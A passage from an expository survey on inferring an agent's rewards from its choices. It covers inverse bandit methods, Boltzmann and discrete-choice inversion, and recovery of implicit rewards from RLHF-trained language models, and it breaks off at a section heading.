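Suppose the friend in the casino has a million plays to make, and gives up on a machine only when its results are clearly worse than the other's. If A pays on 60% of plays and B on 10%, the friend needs about 440 plays of each machine to be sure. If B pays on 50%, the friend needs about 11,000. In both cases the friend ends up playing only A, so an observer needs to know when the friend gave up on B to tell whether it pays on 10% or 50% of plays.

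Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a method for estimating the gaps from one record of a learner's choices. They call the task the *inverse bandit* problem.

### Estimating a gap from the moment of giving up

The simplest learner to read uses *successive elimination*. In each cycle, it plays every surviving option once. After n cycles, it has n results for each option, and it gives each average a margin of error called a *confidence width*. For a learner with T rounds in total, the standard choice is

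width = √(2 ln T / n).

The learner drops an option once its average is at least two widths below the best average.

The observer can calculate the width because it depends on T and n but not on the rewards. The option's average was less than two widths behind in the last cycle before the learner dropped it, and at least two widths behind one cycle later. The difference between the averages must therefore have been very close to two widths, so the observer uses two widths as the estimate of the gap.

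If there are 10,000 rounds and the learner drops an option after 800 cycles, the width is √(2 × 9.21 / 800) ≈ 0.152, so the estimated gap is about 0.30. The learner's averages are also uncertain. If each play pays one coin or nothing, the difference between two averages of 800 plays has a standard deviation of at most 0.025. The true gap is therefore probably between 0.25 and 0.35, though this rough calculation ignores that the learner's results determined when it dropped the option.

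An option dropped after 200 cycles would have an estimated gap of 0.61, and one dropped after 3,200 cycles a gap of 0.15. If the learner never drops an option, the observer gets only an upper limit on the gap. In the casino, 10,000 plays allow 5,000 cycles, after which two widths are still 0.12. The true gap is 0.1, so a friend using this method would probably still be alternating between the machines.

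The width gives the observer a unit for measuring rewards, which a record of best choices doesn't provide. If every reward doubles, this learner gives up on bad options about four times sooner.

A similar method works for UCB, which plays the option with the highest optimistic estimate, the sum of the option's average and its width. UCB never drops an option for good, so the observer looks for the last time the learner played B and later returned to A. The higher sum switched from B to A between those plays, so the two sums were nearly equal around then, and the difference between the averages was close to the difference between the widths. If the learner had played A 9,000 times and B 150 times, the widths were 0.045 and 0.350, which gives a gap of about 0.30 between the averages.

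In both methods, the observer assumes the most-played option is the best and has to know the formula for the width. If the formula is right except for an unknown constant factor, all the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor, so the observer can still tell that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

### Limits on what an observer can learn

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. Suppose the learner is expected to play a suboptimal option n times, where n is at least 1. There are then two problems with different rewards for that option such that any observer's expected error is at least

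1 / (16√n)

in one of them. This assumes that each play pays one coin or nothing, and that every option's chance of paying is between 25% and 75%. The limit applies even to an observer who sees the rewards, because n noisy results aren't enough to tell the two problems apart.

For successive elimination and UCB, the estimates above have an error of at most order √(log n / n) when the number of options is fixed. Not seeing the rewards therefore increases the observer's error by little more than a logarithmic factor.

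Other no-regret learners reveal almost nothing about the gaps. An *explore-then-commit* learner plays at random for about T^(2/3) rounds (464 when T is 10,000), then always plays the option with the highest average reward. Its regret is at most of order T^(2/3), but the length of its exploration doesn't depend on the rewards, and its final choice shows only which option had the highest average.

An observer who doesn't know the algorithm can't reliably estimate the gap from the number of plays. Many good learners play a bad option about c · log T / gap² times, but the constant c depends on the algorithm and can differ between options. If the observer's value for c is four times the true value, the estimated gap is twice the true gap. A longer record doesn't correct this error, because the number of plays grows in proportion to log T.

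### Better learners are harder to read

In the examples above, the learner using successive elimination played B 800 times and lost about 240 coins. The UCB learner played B 150 times and lost about 45 coins, but its record is less informative. By the same rough calculation as before, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is up to 0.041 for UCB, compared with 0.025 for successive elimination.

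Guo and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. With two options, the observer's error is of order √(gap / regret), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. If the learner's regret grows like log T, the error falls only about as fast as 1/√(log T). Halving the error from a record of 10,000 rounds would then require a record of about 10 quadrillion rounds.

A learner's rewards are easier to infer when it explores more. Guo and colleagues study learners that replace ln T in the width with (T^α − 1)/α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25 and T = 10,000, this term is 36 instead of 9.2. The learner plays bad options about four times as often, and the observer's error falls by about half. Regret grows like T^α instead of ln T, but the observer's error falls much faster as the record gets longer.

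Their simulations support this. They ran UCB learners with α = 0.15 and α = 0.25 on two options with mean rewards of 1 and 0.5. At any given time, the behaviour of the learner with the higher regret gave a more accurate estimate of the rewards. When they plotted the squared error against regret instead of time, the two curves coincided, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to regret.

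With four options, the gaps were hardest to estimate for the worst options, because the learner stopped trying them soonest. An observer therefore learns most about the options that were nearly as good as the best one. This helps more with finding a replacement for the best option than with finding out how bad the worst one is.

Guo and colleagues also tested the method on the battery-charging problem. They used laboratory measurements and physical simulations to model battery lifetimes under different charging protocols, and had a UCB learner search for the protocol with the longest lifetime. With 20 protocols, their reported estimates became more accurate as the record got longer.

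They also compared two temperature settings. In one, the longest expected lifetime was only about 7% above the shortest, and in the other it was more than double. One protocol had a similar lifetime in both settings, but its estimate was more accurate in the first, where its lifetime was closer to the best and the learner kept trying it for longer. These tests show that the method can cope with realistic rewards, but they used a simulated learner whose exact settings the observer knew. A real laboratory's records might not follow any known algorithm so closely.

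### Options that share features

When options share features, the learner can also use each reward to learn about options it hasn't played. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) uses this to recover the feature weights from a single record. The paper's learner works in phases. At the end of each phase, it drops the options that seem worse than the best by more than a threshold, then halves the threshold.

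The options the learner drops in the last phase are the most useful to an observer, just as near-ties are the most useful for locating a decision boundary. Each one survived the previous threshold but not the final one, so its gap from the best option lies in a narrow range. The observer picks several of these options that differ from the best one in different directions, assigns them all the same estimated gap, and finds the weights that best fit these estimates.

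The accuracy depends on how densely the options surround the best one and how smoothly the set of options curves there. Guha and colleagues measure this smoothness by a number ω and prove that the error is at most of order T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where T is the number of rounds. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million shrinks this bound by a factor of 3.2 when ω = 2. The factor approaches 10 as ω grows, as it would at the best possible rate. The observer must also know which options remained in each phase, which option was best, and its mean reward.

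Xu and colleagues use the early choices of their batched learner differently. Within a batch, the learner picks the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty bonus. The observer can calculate the bonuses from the features of the options played so far. The estimated rewards are harder to calculate because they depend on past rewards the observer can't see, so Xu and colleagues replace those past rewards with their expected values under the unknown true weights.

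Each choice then gives a condition on the weights, as it does for a learner that always picks the best option, but the condition now also depends on the bonuses. If the chosen option's bonus is 0.1 smaller than another option's, its estimated reward must be at least 0.1 higher; if its bonus is 0.1 larger, its estimated reward can be at most 0.1 lower. These conditions limit the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, and the observer chooses the shortest vector that satisfies them all. For Thompson sampling, Xu and colleagues multiply each bonus by a random number. The method's weakness is that it uses expected rewards, while a learner's early estimates rest on only a few noisy results and can be far from their expected values.

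### Reading the learner's beliefs

The methods so far try to recover the true rewards, although the learner acts on its own estimates of them. Hüyük and colleagues distinguish what an agent ought to be optimising from what it appears to be optimising, and try to recover both. One of their methods assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and alternates between sampling the rewards the agent might have seen and improving its estimates of the true weights and the agent's initial beliefs. Their other method, which they used for the liver-transplant data, assumes only that beliefs change smoothly over time. Guha and colleagues point out that neither method is guaranteed to find the right answer, even with unlimited data.

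Petriconi and colleagues find a case in which the observer can calculate the learner's beliefs directly. They start from Thompson sampling, which plays each option with the probability that the learner gives to its being the best. These probabilities are hard to convert back into beliefs, so they study a similar learner with a simpler formula. Write μ_a for the learner's estimate of option a's mean reward, and σ_a for its uncertainty about that estimate. The learner plays option a with probability

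q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a),

where v is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who knows the probabilities can work backwards:

1. Apply the inverse of v to each probability. The result, z_a, equals (μ_a − κ) / σ_a.
2. Multiply z_a by σ_a to get μ_a − κ. The observer can calculate σ_a, because it depends on how often the learner has played each option but not on the rewards.
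3. Subtract the result for option a from the result for the most-played option. The unknown κ cancels, which leaves the gap that the learner believes in.

Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution, the rewards have a variance of 1, and so do the learner's initial beliefs about each option. After n plays of an option, σ is 1/√(n + 1), so it is 0.1 for A after 99 plays and 0.2 for B after 24. If the learner now plays A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, z is 0.524 for A and −0.524 for B. The learner therefore believes the gap is 0.052 + 0.105 = 0.157, whatever the true gap is.

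The observer needs to know the variance of the rewards and the learner's initial uncertainty. The observer's model of the learner also matters. If the learner in this example used ordinary Thompson sampling, the same 70% would mean a believed gap of only 0.117. Petriconi and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model causes only a small error if its probabilities and believed gaps are close to the learner's own.

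### Stability and coverage

Inversion becomes unreliable when the learner almost always plays one option. The table uses the same uncertainties as the example and shows how the inferred gap changes if the observer overestimates B's probability by one percentage point.

| True probability of B | Believed gap | Gap inferred by the observer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.157 | 0.149 | 0.009 |
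| 10% | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| 2% | 0.616 | 0.564 | 0.052 |
| 1% | 0.698 | 0.616 | 0.082 |
| 0.1% | 0.927 | 0.687 | 0.240 |

The error grows because the curve v is almost flat near 0 and 1, so very different beliefs lead to nearly the same behaviour. If the observer never sees B and estimates its probability as zero, the inferred gap is infinite.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner played an option other than the most-played one and both options had a probability of at least γ. A higher γ makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer rounds. The share of rounds left, called the *coverage*, tends to zero as the learner settles on one option.

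The observer must also estimate the probabilities, and a single choice gives very little information about them. One solution is to watch a learner that keeps its probabilities fixed for a batch of rounds, and count how often it picks each option. With four options and 20,000 rounds, Petriconi and colleagues' formula implies that batches of 500 rounds put every estimated probability within about 9 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Batches of 2,000 rounds reduce the error to about 4 points, but the learner then updates its beliefs only ten times.

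Their main theorem bounds the total error in the inferred gaps, divided by the number of all rounds, including those the observer doesn't use. For a no-regret learner, this average tends to zero if one option is best and the learner's uncertainty shrinks at the usual rate. This happens even if the estimates of the probabilities never improve, largely because the observer uses fewer and fewer rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an observer's estimate of any particular gap becomes accurate.

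### The four-option experiments

Petriconi and colleagues simulated learners with four options whose mean rewards were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and ran each experiment 100 times. In the first experiment, the learner played in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. Raising γ made the inversion more stable and reduced the coverage, as the theory predicts. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities.

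The second experiment tested the method on Thompson sampling and two other randomised algorithms that don't follow the formula exactly. The average error over all rounds fell as the learners settled, but the average error over the rounds used levelled off because few new rounds were added. Inverting a learner with the wrong curve v caused some error, but the error stayed bounded.

These results come from favourable conditions. In the second experiment, the observer knew the exact probabilities in every round, and Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which the learner's behaviour was close enough to their model for the theorem to apply. They also set γ to 0.4, so the observer used only rounds in which two options each had a probability of at least 40%, leaving at most 20% for the other two combined. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when two options have similar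 probabilities, but provides less evidence about options the learner already thought were poor.

### Beliefs or true rewards?

While an agent is still learning, its beliefs predict what it will do next better than the true rewards do, because its choices also reflect its luck so far. Someone who wants to correct the agent's mistakes also needs to know what it believes.

The learner's beliefs are also as close to the true rewards as an observer can expect to get without other information. After n plays of an option, the learner's estimate typically differs from the true mean by order 1/√n, the same order as the limit that Guo and colleagues proved. An observer who knew the learner's beliefs exactly would still have that error. An observer who wants the true rewards can still use the inferred beliefs, giving less weight to those based on few plays.

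Petriconi and colleagues argue that inversion becomes unnecessary once one option dominates, because the sizes of the other gaps no longer help to explain the learner's choices. This is true as long as the options stay the same. But if the best machine breaks down, the learner's next choice depends on its beliefs about the others, and an observer who used only the late part of the record would know almost nothing about those beliefs.

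### When actions change the situation

Similar ideas work for learners whose actions affect what happens next. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined case in which Bob watches Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob can't understand their explanations, but he sees her play improve. He might work out the aim of the game from her improvements and end up playing better than she does.

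In their model, the learner works out the long-term value of each action under its current policy, then adopts a new policy that favours actions with higher values. An observer who knows both policies and how actions change the state can infer the rewards. The answer is unique apart from *shaping*, which means adding rewards that depend on the current state and cancel out over time, so they don't change which policy is best.

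In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer two successive policies of a learner. The second policy scored 0.72, while an agent trained on the inferred rewards scored 5.68, the maximum possible. When the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each policy, it still beat the learner for three of the four learning methods they tried.

Jacq and colleagues also tested four simulated robots. In three cases, the observer's improvement over the learner's starting performance was 40% to 54% larger than the learner's own. In the fourth, a hopping robot, the observer did worse than the learner had at the start, possibly because the robot often fell over early in training and the observer inferred that falling was rewarded. The three successes are a little less surprising given that they stopped watching each learner before it had finished improving, and the observer then practised for two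 million steps.

Real learners don't always improve from one policy to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes instead that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to increase its reward fastest, though too large a step can make performance worse. Each reward function implies a different direction, so the observer looks for the rewards whose implied directions best match the changes in the policy. If the size of the learner's steps is unknown, the observer can determine the rewards only up to a common factor, because larger rewards with smaller steps would produce the same changes.

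Ramponi and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues represent the reward with a neural network instead, so the observer doesn't have to choose the features. To estimate the learner's policy at each stage, they pool its behaviour over several neighbouring attempts. A larger pool contains more data but mixes policies that differ more.

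### Keeping or discarding the early record

To find the best action or the decision boundary, an observer can discard the learner's early choices, as Kong and colleagues do, and needs to know very little about the learner's algorithm. An observer who knows how the learner explores may do better by keeping the early choices, since they contain extra comparisons between options.

When a learner faces the same decision repeatedly, its early choices are the main evidence of how much the options' rewards differ. An observer who wants to infer the learner's beliefs needs the early record even to interpret a late choice, because the learner's uncertainty depends on every choice it has made so far.

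An observer who assumes the wrong algorithm can do worse by using the early choices than by discarding them. Suppose an explore-then-commit learner has two machines and 10,000 rounds. It plays each machine about 232 times and then commits to one. An observer who thinks the learner is using successive elimination will calculate a gap of 2 × √(2 × 9.21 / 232) ≈ 0.56, whether the true gap is 0.5 or 0.01. With more machines, the observer might notice that the learner dropped all the losing machines at once, which is unlikely under successive elimination unless their gaps are similar. With only two machines, the order of the early plays might reveal the mistake, since successive elimination alternates between the machines and this learner plays them at random.

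## Converged behaviour that stays random: reading reward differences from frequencies

Some learners never settle on a single action. For years, a diner may go to one restaurant on most Fridays, to a second on some and to a third occasionally. The diner's behaviour has converged if these shares have stopped changing, even though each week's choice is still random. If the diner goes to better restaurants more often, the shares continue to provide evidence about how much the restaurants differ in reward. A learner who always picks the best option stops providing this evidence.

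### From frequencies to gaps

The usual model of choices that stay random is the Boltzmann policy. Write R(a) for the reward of action a and p(a) for its probability. Then

p(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(β · R) over all the actions. Dividing p(a) by p(b) cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

R(a) − R(b) = ln(p(a) / p(b)) / β.

Suppose the diner's shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. If β is 1, the favourite restaurant's reward exceeds the second's by ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 and the third's by ln 7 ≈ 1.95. If β is 5, the gaps are only 0.25 and 0.39. The diner could therefore be careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones. Both explanations produce the same shares, so more Fridays would not help the observer choose between them.

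The observer does learn the ratio of the gaps. The second restaurant's gap is 64% of the third's, whatever β is. Knowing one gap from another source fixes β and all the other gaps. Cao and colleagues work out every reward function that fits a given policy of this kind, assuming that the observer knows β. They point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect sets β to 1.

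Even an observer who knows β can't recover a constant common to all the rewards. Adding 3 to every reward multiplies every term exp(β · R) by the same factor, which cancels when divided by Z. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting independent numbers. Three shares that add up to 1 contain only two, which is too few to determine three rewards. The observer therefore can't tell whether the diner loves all three restaurants or merely puts up with them. If staying home is also an option, the observer can at least compare each restaurant's reward with the reward of staying home.

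When actions affect what happens next, the same formula gives differences between the actions' long-term values instead of their immediate rewards.

The diner is not a no-regret learner, because with β = 1 the average loss is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 1.95 ≈ 0.45 every Friday for as long as the diner keeps varying their choice. The impossibility result for no-regret learners relied on a learner that stops trying inferior actions, but the diner keeps trying them.

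### A guarantee for a learner that is still improving

A real learner doesn't know the rewards at the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it follows a Boltzmann policy based on its current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. If e_t is the largest error in the estimates in round t, they require

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1. The learner's average error therefore tends to zero.

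The observer treats each action's share of the rounds so far as its probability and applies the formula above. Since the common constant is unknowable, the observer fixes the sum of the rewards in advance. Estimates begin once the learner has tried every action, because the logarithm of a zero share is infinite. Suppose there are K actions and T rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ε, the observer's largest reward error in every later round t is at most

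(2 / (β · κ_t)) × √( 2 · ln(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1) ) + f(t − 1) / (κ_t · (t − 1)).

Here κ_t is the smallest probability of any action, counting both the observed shares and the Boltzmann policy for the true rewards.

The square-root term accounts for the random difference between the observed shares and the learner's average probabilities. This difference is of order 1/√t, and the logarithm inside the root makes the bound hold for all actions and rounds at once.

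The term with f accounts for the learner's estimation errors. If each reward estimate is off by at most e, each probability is off by at most βe/2. The learner's average probabilities over the past rounds are therefore off by at most β/2 times its average error, f(t − 1)/(t − 1). Converting probabilities back into rewards introduces a factor of 2/β, so β cancels.

Both parts are divided by κ_t because the observer needs logarithms of the probabilities. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% changes its logarithm by 0.02, while raising one from 2% to 3% changes it by 0.41.

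If f(t) is √t, the observer's total error grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average error tends to zero. This rate treats κ_t as a constant, which is about 0.1 for the diner. With β = 1 and ε = 5%, the luck part of the bound is 1.06 after 10,000 rounds, more than half of the largest gap, and 0.12 after a million rounds.

The theorem also bounds the weaker measures of error. If every reward estimate is within e of the true reward, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action, and the divergence between the estimated and true Boltzmann policies is at most 2βe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can keep the total divergence to order β√(K · T). Their theorem already implies growth like √T, so the main open question is whether the bound can avoid depending on the smallest probability.

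### When bad actions become rare

The smallest probability can be tiny. Suppose β is 10 and the two inferior actions have gaps of 0.8 and 1.0. Their odds relative to the best action are e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000, and e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. In 10,000 rounds, the observer should see the better of the two about three times on average, and has a 64% chance of never seeing the worse one.

After a million rounds, the luck part of the bound is about 27, although no two rewards differ by more than 1. It falls below 0.1 only after about 120 billion rounds.

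This is far too pessimistic, because the proof allows as much random error in the share of a rare action as in the share of a common one. By a rough calculation, if the learner has played a rare action n times, the logarithm of its share has a typical error of 1/√n. After a million rounds, the learner has played the worst action about 45 times, so this error is about 0.15. Dividing by β = 10 gives an error of 0.015 in the gap.

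A high β therefore makes bad actions rare but each one more informative. The table applies the same rough calculation to a million rounds with two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and assumes the observer knows β.

| β | Share of the worse action | Typical error in the inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.020 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.0023 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.015 |
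| 15 | 0.00003% | Action probably never seen |

When β is small, the learner takes the two actions almost equally often, and dividing by β magnifies the noise. The observer can estimate the reward difference most precisely when the learner takes the worse action about 8% of the time.

Early rounds also bias the estimate more when an action is rare. Suppose the learner with β = 10 knows nothing for its first 100 rounds, chooses evenly among the three actions, and then learns the true rewards. It plays the worst action about 33 times in those 100 rounds and then only once in 22,000. An observer who uses the whole record will estimate the largest reward gap at about 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.94 after a million, but the true gap is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer uses the whole record, so its bias shrinks only as later rounds dilute the early ones. Discarding the first 100 rounds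 would avoid the bias.

### The economists' version

Economists know this inversion from the study of *discrete choice*. In their model, a person values each option at its reward plus a random term and picks the option with the highest total. The random term could be a passing mood or some detail missing from the data. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a Boltzmann policy. A wider spread of the random term corresponds to a lower β.

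In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that, even when choices affect the future, choice probabilities determine the differences in value between options once the observer assumes a distribution for the random term. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that to get from values to utilities, the economists' word for rewards, the observer must assume the distribution of the random term, how heavily the person discounts the future, and the utility of one reference option.

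The assumed distribution matters most for rare choices. Suppose a person picks A on 70% of occasions and B on 30%. Gumbel terms with β = 1 imply a reward gap of 0.85, and normally distributed terms with the same spread imply 0.95. If the person instead picks A on 99.9% of occasions, the implied gap is 6.9 with Gumbel terms and 5.6 with normal terms. We can't tell from the shares alone which distribution is right.

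### Does the randomness reflect values?

The inversion works only if the learner takes worse actions less often *because* they are worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the Boltzmann policy as a model of failing to optimise rather than, in itself, a model of learning or exploration. They also concede that it is an odd model of human limits, since a person would need to know the rewards exactly to choose with these probabilities.

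Other sources of randomness can produce similar shares. Suppose a learner picks the best of three actions, except in 45% of rounds, when it picks one of the three at random. The shares are 70%, 15% and 15%. With β = 1, an observer would infer that the rewards of both inferior actions are 1.54 below the best action's, but the true gaps could be 0.01 and 100.

Leftover exploration causes a different error. Suppose a learner has played B 150 times in 10,000 rounds, and its plays of B grow in proportion to the log of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, it will have played B about 225 times. With β = 1, the inferred gap rises from 4.2 to 8.4, although the rewards haven't changed. An observer can detect this error by checking whether the inferred gap keeps growing.

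Habit is visible in the order of the choices. If the diner chose a restaurant independently each Friday, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they would return to the previous week's restaurant 54% of the time. If they return 90% of the time, each restaurant's overall share of visits may depend on how long each habit happened to last.

Removing an option provides another check. If the favourite restaurant closes, a Boltzmann diner will split future visits between the other two in the old ratio of 2 to 1. If the learner that slips in 45% of rounds loses its favourite action, the formula predicts an even split between the other two, but the learner will pick the better one 77.5% of the time.

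These checks can rule out the Boltzmann model, but they can't confirm that the inferred rewards have the right sign. A learner that seeks low rewards in the same random way would pass every check.

### Why a trained language model encodes its reward

With language models, an observer has less need to guess where the randomness comes from, because the training method leads to a Boltzmann policy. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces a response y to a prompt x, and training adjusts it towards responses with a higher reward r(x, y). Developers add a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the same model before this training, to limit how far the model changes.

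For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

(expected reward) − λ × (divergence of the trained model from the reference model).

The papers usually call the penalty weight β, but it works like 1/β in the formulas above, since a heavier penalty makes the model respond less to rewards. Write π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

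where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sets out a short proof. For any policy π, the quantity to be maximised equals λ · ln Z(x) minus λ times the divergence of π from π*. The model can't change Z(x), and the divergence is zero only when π is π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(x, y) = λ · ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ · ln Z(x).

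Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in 2023 to develop Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on people's preferences between responses without first fitting a separate reward model.

Inferring reward differences requires comparing the trained model's frequencies with the reference model's. Suppose a model gave response A to some prompt 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time before training, and gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time after. A is still more common, but training multiplied B's probability by 4 and A's by 2/3, a ratio of 6. If λ is 0.1, B's reward is higher than A's by 0.1 × ln 6 ≈ 0.18.

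The term λ · ln Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt but can differ between prompts. The observer can therefore compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but can't tell whether a response to one prompt earned more than a response to another.

Doubling both the rewards and the penalty weight λ also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that an observer who has only the two models can't recover the size of the rewards or λ.

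Even an observer who knows the official penalty weight can get the reward differences wrong. Some developers train in rounds, replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model before each new round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every round reaches the optimum, k rounds have the same effect as one round with the penalty weight divided by k. After five rounds with λ = 0.1, the model behaves as if λ had been 0.02. An observer who compares it with the original reference model and uses 0.1 will estimate every reward difference at five times its true size.

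When a model works as an agent, calling tools or talking to users, the log-ratio of the two models reflects more than the immediate reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the environment responds unpredictably, the log-ratio times λ equals the *advantage* of an action, which is the action's long-term value minus the value of the current situation. For example, opening the right file can have a large advantage even if the reward comes only when the task is finished. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the log-ratio gives differences between action values, and that recovering the values themselves requires a baseline for each state.

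All of this assumes that training has reached the optimum, but in practice developers stop earlier. Many also use algorithms that have no explicit penalty and instead clip each update to keep it small. Oh and colleagues argue that their result extends to these algorithms because clipping keeps the trained model close to the reference model. But a model can be close to the reference without having the exponential form that the identity requires.

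### Recovering known rewards from samples

Researchers can test the inversion by training a model on a known reward and then trying to reconstruct that reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR³* with five existing reward models, starting each time from the language model Llama-2-7B. Their method uses only samples from the model before and after training. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the original, and trains a network to score the trained model's response highest. All five responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

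The rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 84% to 88% of cases, the same response in a pair scored higher under both rewards. Increasing the number of pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. Correlations and rankings ignore scale, so these results don't show whether the gaps between reconstructed rewards were the right size.

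Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers 46% to 49% of the time over those of the models they were meant to reproduce, where 50% would mean no preference. In a separate comparison, training on the reconstructed reward scored 48.1%, while Direct Preference Optimization, which treated the trained model's responses as preferred and never built a separate reward, scored 49.6%. Reproducing the behaviour therefore didn't require an explicit reward, but having one let Beigi and colleagues take it apart and look for undesirable features, such as a bonus for padding.

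In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, as in the transplant example. They start with a broad distribution over the weights and narrow it in five rounds, using a new fifth of the data each time.

In a test on helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's response above the original model's in 72.5% of pairs for a one-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for an eight-billion-parameter one. The 84% to 88% above measured agreement with the known reward, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. A trained model still gives many of the same responses as before, and occasionally worse ones, so even the true reward would not always rank its response higher.

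Bou and colleagues also trained models on the inferred rewards, in a task where the known reward penalised toxic text. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and stopping mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the known reward, without these problems. A reward that separates the old responses fairly well can still fail when training leads a model to new responses that score highly.

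*Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on the pairs that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports better results than standard methods on detoxified models. This is similar to using near-ties to locate a decision boundary.

### Reading the probabilities directly

An observer with access to both models doesn't need to collect samples, because the models assign a probability to any response. A response with a probability of 1 in 22,000 is then as easy to measure as one with a probability of 70%.

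*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on pairs of proposed routes through a network, where only one route in each pair visited every point exactly once and returned to the start. On new networks, the log-ratio picked out the valid route 99.3% of the time, although the model could not produce a single valid route itself. Training can multiply the probability of a correct answer many times and still leave that answer too unlikely to appear in a sample.

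Razin and colleagues' main finding is less encouraging. They compared log-ratios with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both started from the same language models and learned from the same preference pairs. The table shows how often each ranked new pairs correctly after training on general chat.

| Test pairs | Log-ratio | Ordinary reward model |
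|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| Reworded or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The log-ratio depends heavily on exact wording. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of the same answers, ordinary reward models were always right, while the log-ratios were right about 2% of the time, much worse than chance. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

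These experiments show how far a trained model can be from the ideal policy, under which two equally good phrasings would have the same log-ratio. They don't measure how well an observer can recover a known reward, because the models learned from preferences between responses. An observer should trust the log-ratio most for the kinds of responses that occurred in training.

The choice of reference model also matters. Oh and colleagues advise against one too different from the trained model, because general differences between the two then outweigh the effect of the reward. If the two are too similar, the signal is too weak to tell good actions from bad. Oh and colleagues also report that, with publicly available pairs of models, log-ratios picked out an agent's successful attempts better than purpose-built reward models did.

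Feng and colleagues took a small model from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and used the log-ratio between the two versions as a reward for training other models. The trained small model scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A larger model that started at 56.7% fell to about 50% when they trained it to imitate the small model's answers, but rose to 63.1% when they trained it on the log-ratio. Another model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 48.3% to 58.3%.

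Feng and colleagues did not know the scale of the inferred reward, so they could not choose a suitable penalty weight in advance and adjusted it automatically during training. They tested whether the log-ratio was useful but did not measure how closely it matched the original reward. The larger model's results still show why someone might want the reward differences as well as the choices, since the small model's answers also reflected its weaknesses.

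## Changing the agent's problem: payments, new environments and transfer

If a learner always picks its best option, its choices don't show how much better that option is. An observer can find out by changing the learner's problem by a known amount. In the casino, the friend has settled on machine A, which is worth 0.6 coins a play, over machine B, which is worth 0.5. If someone offers an extra 0.05 coins for each play of B, the friend stays with A, but at an extra 0.15 coins the friend switches. The friend's switching point is 0.1 coins, which equals the difference in value between the two machines.

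### Measuring a gap with seven offers

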